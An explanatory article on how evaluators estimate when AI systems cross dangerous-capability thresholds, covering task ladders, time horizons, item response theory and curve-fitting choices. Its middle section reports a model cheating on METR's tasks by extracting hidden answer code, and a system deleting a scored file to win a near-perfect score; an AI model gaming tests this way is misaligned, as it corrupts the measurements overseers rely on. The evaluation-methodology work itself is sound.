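# Estimating when an AI system crosses a capability threshold from tasks of rising difficulty

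## What a graded series of tasks is used to find out

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do things that would help a person cause severe harm, or let the system cause it alone. These tests typically cover breaking into computer networks, advising on biological or chemical weapons, and doing long stretches of technical work, including AI research, without supervision. The companies that build the systems run these tests, as do public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and independent groups such as METR, a research non-profit that measures how much work AI systems can do on their own.

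*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how evaluators at Google DeepMind assemble tasks that represent the ways someone might misuse a model, then see whether they can get the model to score highly. The aim is mostly to rule out a dangerous ability. If the score stays low, the developer can argue that the model is incapable of the harm and needs no special safeguards against it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) notes that mistakes in either direction cause problems. A test that misses a dangerous ability can lead to a dangerous release, while one that is too strict holds back a harmless model and may make people distrust the test when it is right.

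The tests serve to place a system above or below a capability threshold, which is a level of a dangerous capability at which a developer or an authority has said that something must change. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that has reached High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and for a model at Critical it requires safeguards during development as well, whatever the plans for release. (The company is now rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).)

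For cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways a model can reach the Critical threshold. One is to find and develop working zero-day exploits, which attack flaws unknown to the software's makers, of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. The other is to devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached this threshold, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. Tests show only whether a model passes or fails particular tasks, so evaluators have to infer from these results whether it could succeed against "many hardened real-world critical systems".

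### Why one pass or one failure seldom settles it

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which involve breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model had completed any task at that level. AISI also has a much longer test, "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and an average of 22 steps across all attempts.

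If AISI had stopped after one attempt, it would probably have recorded a failure on those odds, and readers would have concluded that the model cannot take over a network. The model failed every attempt at a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which concerns industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so those failures showed little about what it could do with the industrial part. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, which is a later saved version of the same model. This checkpoint solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

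The simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access to the network, but could not say whether the model would get into well-defended ones. Even a complete success would therefore not show whether the model had crossed a threshold that, like OpenAI's, requires attacking *hardened* targets.

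Tests of autonomous work raise a different problem, which is how to score runs where the model cheats. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. By METR's count, the January 2026 version of the suite had 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which here means the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard practice, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the time horizon is over 270 hours. If the cheating runs are excluded, it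 is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. It still judged that the model falls short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

Single results can also mislead in more ordinary ways. Test questions leak into training data, so a model can pass from memory. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) contrasts this with incidental failures that make a capable system look weak. Gekker and colleagues describe an undeserved pass in which an AI system, scored on matching the contents of a certain file, deleted the file, output nothing, and got a nearly perfect score. They also describe the reverse, in which a system completes 90% of a procedure correctly, makes a mistake at the last step,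 and gets zero.

Testers are usually more likely to underestimate a dangerous ability than to overestimate it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, since someone else may try harder or try something different.

### From test results to a danger in the world

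Anyone who concludes from test results that a system has become dangerous makes three inferences in a row:

1. The results of many attempts give a level on a scale of difficulty.
2. That level lies at or above the capability threshold.
3. The threshold marks a real danger, so that a system which reaches it could do harm that a weaker system could not.

More testing can improve the estimate of a system's capability level, but it can't correct a threshold set in the wrong place. This is the practical reason to separate capability measurement from threat modelling, as *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* recommends. The paper is by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks. Determining a risk level requires both measurement, which establishes what a system can do under controlled conditions, and threat modelling, which works out who might do harm, by what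 route, and how much ability that route demands.

A threat can usually come about through several combinations of abilities, each with its own minimum requirements. On Irregular's account, a system poses the risk as soon as it meets any one of these sets of requirements. Its example is an AI agent that attacks large corporate networks by itself. A model that can only write deceptive emails tailored to their targets is irrelevant to that threat, but the risk changes dramatically if the model also has even basic skill at exploiting flaws and at lateral movement (getting from one machine to the next inside a network). Reaching a given level on one scale may therefore meet only one of several requirements.

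Gekker and colleagues at Pattern Labs (now Irregular) ask for three properties in a threshold that a model's measured level will be compared with. It should be reasonably convenient to measure, so at least an expert must be able to tell what a threshold such as "high-school level" means for the skill in question. It should correspond strongly to the threat, with a stated reason why a model at that level makes the harm more likely. And it should be easy to resolve, so that experts who look at the same results agree on whether the model has exceeded it. They call this last property crucial. People should argue about the threshold while they design the test, before they see a particular model's results.

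Their worked example is a software developer with no security training who works at a power plant or other critical infrastructure and decides to attack it. Their proposed threshold is that the AI system can generate code that moves through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server, 10% of the time. Evaluators can test this against the security products that such plants in that country must use. OpenAI's Critical threshold is tied just as clearly to a threat, but it contains no success rate and leaves open how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a "hardened" one must be, so people can't settle much of the argument over whether a system has crossed it until the results are in.

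Some evaluators use the measured level to forecast later capabilities, then compare the forecast with the threshold. In its report on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked whether the model fitted the historical trend, extended the trend forward, and compared the predicted capabilities with its threat models. Developers also act at a level below the one they believe to be dangerous, and the gap between the two levels is called the safety margin.

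The hardest inference to check is the one from crossing a threshold to real-world danger. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that an impressive skill becomes dangerous only when it weakens some constraint on a particular actor's credible path to harm. Its clearest numbers come from biology. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found no significant effect of AI on whether they completed the multi-stage work. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it does not settle the matter for current ones. Together, though, the two results show that a large gain on a written test can occur without a detectable gain in laboratory work.

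### The parts of a task ladder

To estimate a system's level of capability, evaluators use a task ladder, a set of tasks ordered by difficulty. Each level of difficulty is called a rung and may hold one task or many. An early protocol from METR, published in 2024, has seven rungs. The lowest holds research questions and coding jobs that take a person one to four minutes, and tasks get four times as long with each rung. On the middle rung, where tasks take one to four hours, the system has to build a phishing site with a plausible domain, login page and email. On the top rung, where tasks take 64 to 256 hours, it has to find a vulnerability in a network, write a worm to exploit it, and turn the network into a botnet (a group of hijacked machines under one controller).

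A run is one attempt by the system at one task, normally scored as success or failure. If a model succeeds in two of five runs of the phishing task, its success rate is 40%. Evaluators repeat runs because, as METR found, the outcome can vary a great deal between attempts, even with the same system and instructions.

Plotting a system's success rate against task difficulty gives a success curve, which shows how the probability of success changes as tasks get harder. A system might solve nearly every ten-minute task, half of the three-hour tasks and none of the week-long ones. Irregular describes the curve as typically starting near 100% on easy tasks, dropping through a middle zone and ending at a boundary beyond which tasks are very probably too hard for the system.

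A pooling rule turns the results of many runs into one estimated level. Irregular suggests fixing a success rate in advance, for instance 10%, and reading off the difficulty at which the curve of success rate against difficulty crosses it. METR's 2024 protocol instead averages the success rates on each rung, adds up the averages and converts the sum into hours. Other evaluators read the curve at 50%, or credit the system with the hardest task it has solved at least once. Irregular concedes that any single number loses information, but defends using one because decision-makers often need it.

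Elicitation means getting a system to show its full ability, through better prompts, tools, a larger budget or repeated attempts. If a model fails a hacking task when it can't run code but solves it once it has a command line, it had the ability all along. Under METR's protocol, evaluators should keep improving the set-up on practice tasks until another team could not rapidly and predictably do better. AISI sometimes deliberately limits elicitation. For its comparisons over time, it caps each task at 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. In its network simulations, it allows up to 100 million.

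A careful statement of a capability level therefore includes the conditions under which it holds. For example, AISI states that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided it runs in AISI's set-up with 2.5 million tokens per task and the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite.

### An invented ladder

Bugs, gaps and disputes about scoring in real ladders make it hard to see what a pooling rule does by itself, so this example uses an invented ladder and an invented system. The ladder has eight rungs. Within each rung, all tasks take a skilled human the same time and are equally hard for the system.

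| Time for a skilled human | True success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 min | 95% |
| 30 min | 88% |
| 1 h | 73% |
| 2 h | 50% |
| 4 h | 27% |
| 8 h | 12% |
| 16 h | 5% |
| 32 h | 2% |

The rates follow a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians commonly fit to pass-or-fail data. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. At 2 hours the system succeeds half the time, so the odds are 1 and the log-odds 0. Each doubling of the task length takes one unit off the log-odds, which amounts to dividing the odds by about 2.7. For a task of *t* hours this gives

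p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(log₂(t/2)))

and at 4 hours, for example, 1 / (1 + 2.718), or 27%.

An evaluator can only estimate these true rates from runs. Suppose two evaluators each run the system once on a task from the 4-hour rung. The chance that one reports a pass and the other a failure is 2 × 0.27 × 0.73, or about 39%, even though the system is the same and the tasks are equally hard. With more runs, both evaluators' estimates would approach 27%.

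The table already gives the success rates that unlimited runs would produce, and they still don't place the system at a single level. The system almost always finishes a 15-minute task. It finishes a task that takes a full working day about one time in eight, and one that would take a skilled person four days one time in fifty.

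## How the difficulty of a task is measured

The invented ladder states how long each task takes a skilled human. Evaluators of real systems have to find those times or order the tasks another way. Some evaluators time people doing the tasks, some ask experts to estimate, and some use results from hacking competitions. Others rank tasks by the experience a person would need, or infer the order from AI systems' results alone. A task can rank high on one of these scales and low on another, so the estimated level depends partly on which scale the evaluator chose.

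### Timed work and expert guesses

The most direct method is to give a task to several people with the right skills, record how long each takes to finish it correctly, and use an average of these times to measure the task's difficulty. METR hired professional software developers to set times for its tasks this way.

Leaving out people who give up makes a task look shorter than it is. Suppose five engineers attempt a task. Three finish, in 1, 2 and 4 hours, and two give up after 8. The geometric mean of the three who finished (an average suited to times that differ by multiples) is 2 hours, but the median of all five is 4 hours. On the invented ladder, the evaluator would expect the system to succeed 50% of the time if the task is rated at 2 hours, but 27% if it is rated at 4. The error probably grows towards the top of the ladder, where more people give up. The measured time also depends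 on who counts as skilled and whether they already know the code. Few evaluators can pay several specialists to spend 200 hours each on one task.

Evaluators often ask experts to estimate how long a task takes. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses experts' estimates of how long a human expert would need for both its software tasks and its hacking tasks. This method is cheap and works for tasks of any length, but an expert who knows the solution may underestimate how long someone new to the task would spend on approaches that fail. If every estimate is half the true time, the 50% point will also be half its true value, and running the AI system more times won't reveal the mistake.

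Guesses of task length that are too high for some tasks and too low for others flatten the success curve. Suppose half the tasks labelled "8 hours" really take 4 hours and half take 16. If a hypothetical system succeeds at 27% of the first group and 5% of the second, the evaluator records a success rate of about 16% for 8-hour tasks, when the true rate is 12%. At the 2-hour label, the same errors cancel out and the rate stays at 50%, so they distort the middle of the curve less than its ends.

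### First solve times and Peters's six minutes

Organisers of hacking competitions log the moment at which a team first submits the correct answer to a task, known to participants as "first blood". Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from competitions around the world, comes with these times. The hardest task took the first team about 25 hours. (The errors in such a scale can spread, since *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) uses Cybench results as an indicator in estimating harm.)

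A first solve time measures how long the fastest team took, so it depends on how many teams compete as well as on how hard the task is. Suppose a typical team needs 8 hours for a task, and a team one standard deviation faster needs half as long. With 10 teams in the competition, the first correct answer typically arrives after about 2 hours 45 minutes. With 50 teams it arrives after 1 hour 40 minutes, and with 200 after 1 hour 12 minutes, even though the task and the typical team are the same.

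Solve times can overstate the work a task takes because teams work on several tasks during a competition, and the clock may run for hours before anyone opens a particular one. They can also understate it when several members work on the task at once. If four people do, a solve after 7.5 hours could represent 30 hours of human work. Correcting for either error requires a record of who worked on each task and when.

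*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applies METR's method to hacking. Peters combined five sets of tasks, 552 in all, ranging from one-second terminal commands to Cybench's 25-hour challenge, and gave each model one attempt at each task. The best models of mid-2025 succeeded half the time at tasks that take people about six minutes, compared with METR's figure of about an hour for software engineering.

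Part of that tenfold gap may be real. Peters points out that a single wrong step can make an exploit fail, with little feedback, whereas a programmer gets more chances to debug. But he thinks much of the gap could come from his reference times, which were set by elite teams who probably work much faster than the developers METR hired. If his times were all a quarter of what an ordinary expert needs, six minutes would become 24.

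Only the 40 Cybench tasks had first solve times. Peters, a software engineer with no professional background in hacking, estimated the rest, most of them with help from an AI model. He used Cybench tasks as reference points for the harder competition tasks, so the speed of the elite teams probably influenced those estimates too. o4-mini did slightly better than the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters attributes this to noise from single attempts and too few long tasks.

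When Peters returned to the study with Jack Payne late in 2025, he listed among its clear limitations the single attempt at each task, the AI-assisted times, and the fact that all the longer tasks came from competitions, which cover only a small part of real offensive work. The two planned to run each task three to five times, add tasks built on real vulnerabilities, and pay a security expert for time estimates, which they would check against first solve times where these exist.

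The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports later work by Lyptus Research, which estimates a time horizon of roughly three hours for two models from early 2026. That is thirty times Peters's figure. Lyptus also estimates that the horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, it would grow about 2.6 times in the roughly eight months between the two sets of models. Unless progress was far faster than the trend, most of the gap must come from differences in the tasks, the human completion times and the test conditions.

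### How well human time predicts AI success

Even accurate human times are useful only if AI systems fail more often on longer tasks. Peters checked this with McFadden's pseudo-R², which compares predictions based on task length with predictions that give every task the same chance of success. It is 0 when task length doesn't improve the predictions and 1 when the predictions are certain and always right. His models scored between 0.25 and 0.40, a range he says is generally considered a good fit.

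Those values look low partly because this measure rarely gets near 1. On the invented ladder, human time determines the chance of success exactly, yet with equal numbers of runs on each rung the measure is only about 0.44, because knowing that a run has a 50% chance of success doesn't tell you whether it will succeed. Peters's tasks cover a much wider range of lengths, though, so an equally steep curve would normally score higher on them. Human time clearly helped predict which hacking tasks the models solved, but it clearly missed something too. His data can't show how much of the error comes from poor time estimates and how much from tasks that are hard for people and models in different ways.

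### Skill tiers

AISI also sorts its hacking tasks into four tiers by the skill and experience a human would need to complete them: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Apprentice tasks require less than a year of experience, and expert tasks typically require more than ten. The best models succeeded in fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice tasks in late 2023, and in about 50% by 2025.

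Tiers reflect the expertise a task requires, which completion time does not measure. Copying a thousand records by hand takes days but no expertise, while an expert might take ten minutes to spot a subtle cryptographic flaw that a beginner would never find. Tiers also fit the way people describe threats, because a system that solves expert-level tasks might give a beginner skills that used to take a decade to learn.

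Difficulty tiers rank tasks but don't measure how much harder one tier is than the next. The step from apprentice to practitioner may not be as large as the step from practitioner to expert, so a 50% point that falls between two tiers can't be expressed as an amount of difficulty. Tasks within a tier can also differ widely, and a model's average for the tier may reflect a few easy ones. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* describes a finer scoring system for how hard it is to find a vulnerability and develop an exploit for it.

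### Difficulty fitted from AI results

Item response theory dispenses with human performance. It is a family of statistical models, developed for exams, that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together from the results. The simplest member is the one-parameter model, or Rasch model. It gives each system an ability θ and each task a difficulty *b*, and sets the probability of success at

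p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Under the Rasch model, a system succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The invented ladder of tasks follows this model, with ability θ = 0 and difficulty b = log₂(t/2), where t is the time a human takes to do the task. An ordinary Rasch fit instead estimates the difficulties from the results of several systems.

Take two systems and two tasks, with enough runs to know the success rates:

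| | Task X | Task Y |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 88% | 50% |
| System B | 50% | 12% |

The log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty, θ − b. For A they are 2 on X and 0 on Y, and for B they are 0 on X and −2 on Y. So A is 2 units abler than B, and Y is 2 units harder than X. The log-odds determine only these differences, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) fixes the zero point in a common way, by setting the mean ability to zero. Here that gives A an ability of 1 and B an ability of −1, and gives X a difficulty of −1 and Y a difficulty of 1.

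Suppose a third system, C, has attempted only X and succeeds 73% of the time. Its log-odds are 1, so its ability is 0, and the model predicts log-odds of −1 on Y, or a success rate of 27%. Real results never fit the model exactly, so a program searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) fitted this model to results from eleven AI agents. Each agent made four attempts at each of 250 tasks that required finding and repairing vulnerabilities in real software. These tasks test defence, but the statistics are the same for attack. On the task of median difficulty, the fitted model predicts a 77% chance of success for the top group of agents, 61% for the middle group and 42% for the lowest. It places 66 tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) above the ability of the strongest agent,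 which means that this agent should solve each of them less than half the time.

Because every agent attempted every task equally often, the fitted abilities rank the agents in the same order as their success rates. In the Rasch model, two systems with the same number of successes on the same runs get the same ability, θ, even if one solved the hardest tasks and failed easy ones. θ therefore doesn't reflect the view that solving the hardest tasks matters most.

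Multiple-choice questions need an adjustment, because a system can guess. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, put 3,773 four-choice questions on biology and chemistry to twelve commercial models. Their curve can't fall below 25%:

p = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The difficulty of a question is b = ln((1 − p) / (p − 0.25)), where *p* is the share of the twelve models that answered it correctly. A question that nine models got right has a difficulty of ln(0.25/0.5), or −0.69, and one that six got right has a difficulty of 0.69. Each model's ability is then estimated from its own answers, with the difficulties held fixed. In chemistry, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 44% of questions correctly and has an estimated ability of −4.09, while GPT-5.5 answered 79.5% correctly and has an estimated ability of 1.21.

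If only three of the twelve models get a question right, the formula doesn't work, because guessing would also produce 25%. Jin and colleagues treat such questions as if the share were 25.1%, which puts them all at the same very high difficulty. CWE-bench has a similar problem with the 20 tasks that no agent solved. The results show that these tasks are hard for current agents but not how hard, so their place on the scale depends on the fitting method. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities may care most about the hardest tasks.

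A fitted difficulty can also reflect things other than the skill the task is supposed to test. Krsteski and Meyer note that it may include the effects of whether the task is feasible, how strictly it is scored, and how familiar it is. For example, a broken task that nobody can complete looks extremely hard, and a task can look easy because its solution appeared in the training data. They also tried to predict fitted difficulty from task descriptions and similar information, which would avoid the need for runs. Across 17 benchmarks, the rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty (1 for an identical order, 0 for no relation) was about 0.40, and it fell to 0.23 on benchmarks the predictor had not seen. For now, evaluators who want this kind of scale still need to do the runs.

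### Whether the order depends on the systems in the sample

A critic can object that difficulty fitted from AI results depends on the systems tested as much as on the tasks, because the same task looks harder when weaker systems attempt it.

The objection is right for plain failure rates. In the example above, Task X has a failure rate of 12% if the sample contains only System A and 50% if it contains only System B. But the gap between Tasks X and Y is 2 units for either system. The model is meant to separate ability from difficulty, which is why Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) prefer it to average failure rates in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*.

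For benchmarks that don't involve acting as an agent, they ranked models by overall capability, divided the ranking into intervals, and took one model from each, plus a few from both ends. The resulting twelve models ranged from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. They then repeated the fit with one model left out at a time and concluded that twelve were enough for stable difficulty estimates. Jin and colleagues ran the same kind of check, and the rank order barely changed, with correlations of 0.99 in biology and 1.00 in chemistry.

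Evaluators can add a new task without re-estimating everything else. Sun and colleagues run models of known ability on the new task and estimate only its difficulty. If System A, with ability 1, succeeds at the task 27% of the time, the log-odds of success are −1, so the difficulty is 2. Replacing a whole set of questions is riskier. Jin and colleagues warn that abilities estimated from different versions of their question bank are not directly comparable. They propose keeping some old questions as anchors, but have so far tested this only on synthetic data.

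The gap in difficulty between X and Y stays the same only while all systems find Y harder than X. If the next system is trained heavily on tasks like Y, it might succeed at 88% of them but only 50% of tasks like X, which would make its gap about −2 in log-odds. Leaving out each of the twelve current models in turn can show that the order doesn't depend on any single one, but not that it will hold for a system built differently from all of them.

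Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that item response theory treats an unexpected failure as random noise, whereas AI systems often fail for systematic reasons, such as the wording or formatting of a question. A change of prompt can therefore shift many results together, which changes the estimate of a system's ability even when the ability itself has not changed.

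### When people and AI systems find different tasks hard

The order of difficulty of tasks can differ between humans and AI systems. Writing a laboratory protocol takes a human expert several hours, but models can do it in seconds, according to AISI. Recognising bacterial colonies in a photograph of a petri dish is presumably quick for a trained biologist, yet until mid-2025 models' answers to image-based laboratory questions of this kind were far worse than the advice of a PhD student in a relevant lab. Models then overtook the experts on these questions too, so such a mismatch can disappear within one generation of systems.

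Success rates fall with every rung of the invented ladder, but different tasks could change that. Suppose each rung has two tasks, and we replace one on the 15-minute rung with a task that the system solves only 5% of the time, perhaps because it involves reading a diagram. We also replace one on the 16-hour rung with a task that it solves 95% of the time, perhaps because it consists of long but routine code. Both rungs now average 50%, the same as the 2-hour rung.

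An evaluator who fits a logistic curve to these results still gets a single 50% point, at about 1 hour 42 minutes instead of 2 hours, but the curve is much flatter. The length at which the fitted success rate is 80% drops from 46 minutes to about 9 minutes, and the length at which it is 10% rises from about 9 hours to about 80 hours, well beyond the longest task in the ladder. The 50% point now describes only the average of this mixture of tasks, and no longer means that the system can do most shorter tasks and few longer ones.

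Fitting difficulty to AI results would put the diagram task near the top of the scale and the routine code near the bottom. This solves the problem for this one system, but not for several systems with different strengths. In CWE-bench, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks at least once that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Some of this is luck, since a system with a 30% chance on a task fails four attempts in a row about a quarter of the time. But the leading system also changes from one class of software weakness to the next, which suggests real differences in skill.

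One remedy is to use a separate series of tasks of rising difficulty for each skill. Jo and Wilson describe another, borrowed from educational testing, in which the evaluator lists the skills each task requires and estimates which of them the system has mastered. In one version, a system is expected to solve a task only if it has all the required skills, so a failure on a quick task can indicate which skill is missing. The method depends on listing the skills correctly.

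If an evaluator wants to use only one scale, the choice depends on the question. Human time suits questions about how much skilled labour a system could replace. Peters stresses that it is also easier for policymakers to understand, since "a six-minute task, half the time" makes sense to them, whereas an ability of 1.21 means nothing outside its own set of tests. Fitted difficulty is better for predicting which tasks a similar system will solve next. For a capability threshold, tasks that the system finds unexpectedly hard or easy may matter more than the choice of scale. If an attack includes a 15-minute step that the system nearly always fails, the system will need help with that step even if its time horizon is long. And if the system nearly always completes a 16-hour task that consists of writing a working exploit, an evaluator who looks only at the task length at which it succeeds half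 the time will miss that ability.

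## The 50% point and other points on the success curve

The estimated level depends heavily on the success rate at which the evaluator reads the curve, such as the 50% that METR uses for its time horizons. It also depends on how the evaluator fits the curve to a limited number of passes and failures.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines the rule precisely. Let p(t) be the chance that the system succeeds at a task picked at random from all those that take a person time *t*. If p(t) falls steadily as tasks get longer, each success rate *q* corresponds to exactly one task length, t_q, where p(t_q) = q. If the curve were level at 50% from 2 hours to 8 hours, any length in that range would qualify as the 50% point, so the point would mean little.

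### Fitting a logistic curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using a suite of 170 tasks. They ran each system about eight times on each task and scored every run as a pass or a failure. Tasks with graded scores needed a pass mark. For a group of machine-learning research tasks, this was the average score people reached after seven to nine hours of work.

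The method assumes that the chance of success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The odds that the system succeeds at a task are (*h*/*t*)^β, where *t* is the time the task takes a skilled human, and *h* and β describe the system. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are 1 whatever the value of β, so the chance of success is one half and *h* is the 50% point. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Doubling the length of a task divides the odds by 2^β, so if β is 1, every doubling halves the odds.

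A program searches for the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Suites often contain families of similar tasks, so Kwa and colleagues give each task in a family of *n* a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 near-identical tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones. To estimate the uncertainty, they draw families, tasks and runs at random from the data, allowing repeats, and do this 10,000 times. The spread of the resulting estimates gives the confidence interval.

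The fit resembles item response theory, but each task's difficulty is set in advance by how long it takes humans, and the steepness of the curve varies by system instead of by task. Each system is therefore fitted separately, so a new model's results can't change an older model's time horizon. They could if the program also estimated difficulty from AI results.

With *h* and β in hand, the evaluator can calculate any other point on the curve:

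t_q = h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

On the invented ladder, *h* is 2 hours and β is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. For the 80% point, 1/q − 1 is 0.25. Raising that to the power 1/β gives 0.38, and multiplying by 2 hours gives about 46 minutes. For the 10% point, 1/q − 1 is 9, and the same steps give 4.6 times 2 hours, or about 9.2 hours. The 10% point is about twelve times as long as the 80% point, even though the system, the tasks and the true success rates are the same in both calculations.

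The gap is probably wider for real systems. Kwa and colleagues found 50% points four to six times as long as the 80% points, compared with 2.6 times on the invented ladder. By the formula above, ratios of four to six correspond to a β between about 0.77 and 1. If the curves keep their shape down to low success rates, the 10% point would be 36 to 100 times as long as the 80% point.

The choice of success rate affects the estimated speed of progress much less than it affects the date on which a system reaches a given task length. In their data, the 50% point doubled every 207 days and the 80% point every 204. But the task length at the 10% point is twelve times the length at the 80% point, a gap of 3.6 doublings. At that speed, an evaluator who uses the 10% point would announce that systems had reached a given length about two years before one who uses the 80% point.

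### Reading the crossing directly

Irregular's rule is to find where the success rates cross a preset level, such as 10%, and this doesn't require a formula for the curve. Irregular treats that crossing as a sign of reasonable ability, but the evaluator decides what counts as reasonable.

On the invented ladder, the unrounded success rates are 11.9% at 8 hours and 4.7% at 16 hours. A straight line between these two points on a logarithmic time axis crosses 10% at about 9.6 hours, close to the 9.2 hours from the logistic curve.

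Only the rungs near the crossing count, so odd results on 15-minute tasks can't shift the answer, but the evaluator discards most of the data. With 20 runs on each rung, there is a 29% chance that the 8-hour rung produces at most one success, which would put the crossing below 8 hours, and a 24% chance that the 16-hour rung produces two or more, which would put a crossing at 16 hours or beyond. With so few successes, the observed rate can even rise as tasks get harder. The line then crosses 10% more than once, and the evaluator needs another rule to choose one of the crossings.

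A logistic fit avoids this by using every run, across all task difficulties. Its extra precision comes from assuming that the curve has the right shape, and the estimates depend most on that assumption where there are few successes to check it.

### Why 50% is the easiest rate to measure

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) explains that METR chose 50% as its main success rate because it is the easiest to estimate robustly. An evaluator learns most about the position of the curve from runs whose outcome is hardest to predict. The variance of a pass-or-fail result with success rate p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 10% and about 0.01 at 99%. Every point except the 50% point also depends on the steepness β, so an error in β moves it, and it moves further the farther it is from 50%.

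With ten runs on each rung of the invented ladder, 95% of logistic fits would give points within roughly these ranges:

| Point | True length | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5 min | 1 to 20 min |
| 80% | 46 min | 25 min to 1 h 24 min |
| 50% | 2 h | 1 h 17 min to 3 h 6 min |
| 10% | 9.2 h | 4.4 to 19 h |

These ranges use the usual large-sample approximation and assume that the true curve is logistic and that all runs are independent. Estimating the 10% point as precisely as the 50% point would take nearly three times as many runs. The 50% point also loses its advantage if the system still passes most of the hardest tasks, as the strongest models now do on METR's and AISI's suites.

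Kwa and colleagues judged their data too limited to measure 95% points with confidence, because doing so requires a very large set of tasks with almost no scoring errors. If one task in a hundred has a faulty scorer that rejects every answer, even a perfect system can't score above 99%.

The 50% point does not measure how steep the curve is. A second system could also have a 50% point of 2 hours but half the β. Its 80% point would then be 18 minutes instead of 46, and its 10% point would be 42 hours instead of 9.2. It would be less reliable on short tasks and much more likely to complete a very long one. If a single success is enough to cause the harm, the second system is more worrying, even though the 50% points are identical.

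The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take humans. Readers also tend to mistake them for the length of time an AI system can work independently, a misreading that METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) warns against. The system may finish a 2-hour task in a few minutes. The same note says that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

An AI system with a time horizon of 2 hours is only loosely comparable to a person who has 2 hours to spend. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the professionals who had set the task times, they got a 50% point of about 1.5 hours, although METR had paid the professionals for up to 8 hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early.

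### METR's correction of March 2026

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the fit. Until 3 March 2026, METR's program scored each pair of *h* and β on how well it matched the results, then subtracted a penalty proportional to β². This technique, known as regularisation, made all the curves slightly too flat.

Most tasks on the ladder are shorter than a strong system's 50% point, so its runs are mostly successful. The penalty flattens the curve fitted to those runs, so the curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The penalty therefore raised the 50% points of strong systems. It lowered those of weak systems, and it generally lowered 80% points across all models. Removing the penalty reduced recent models' 50% points by up to 20%.

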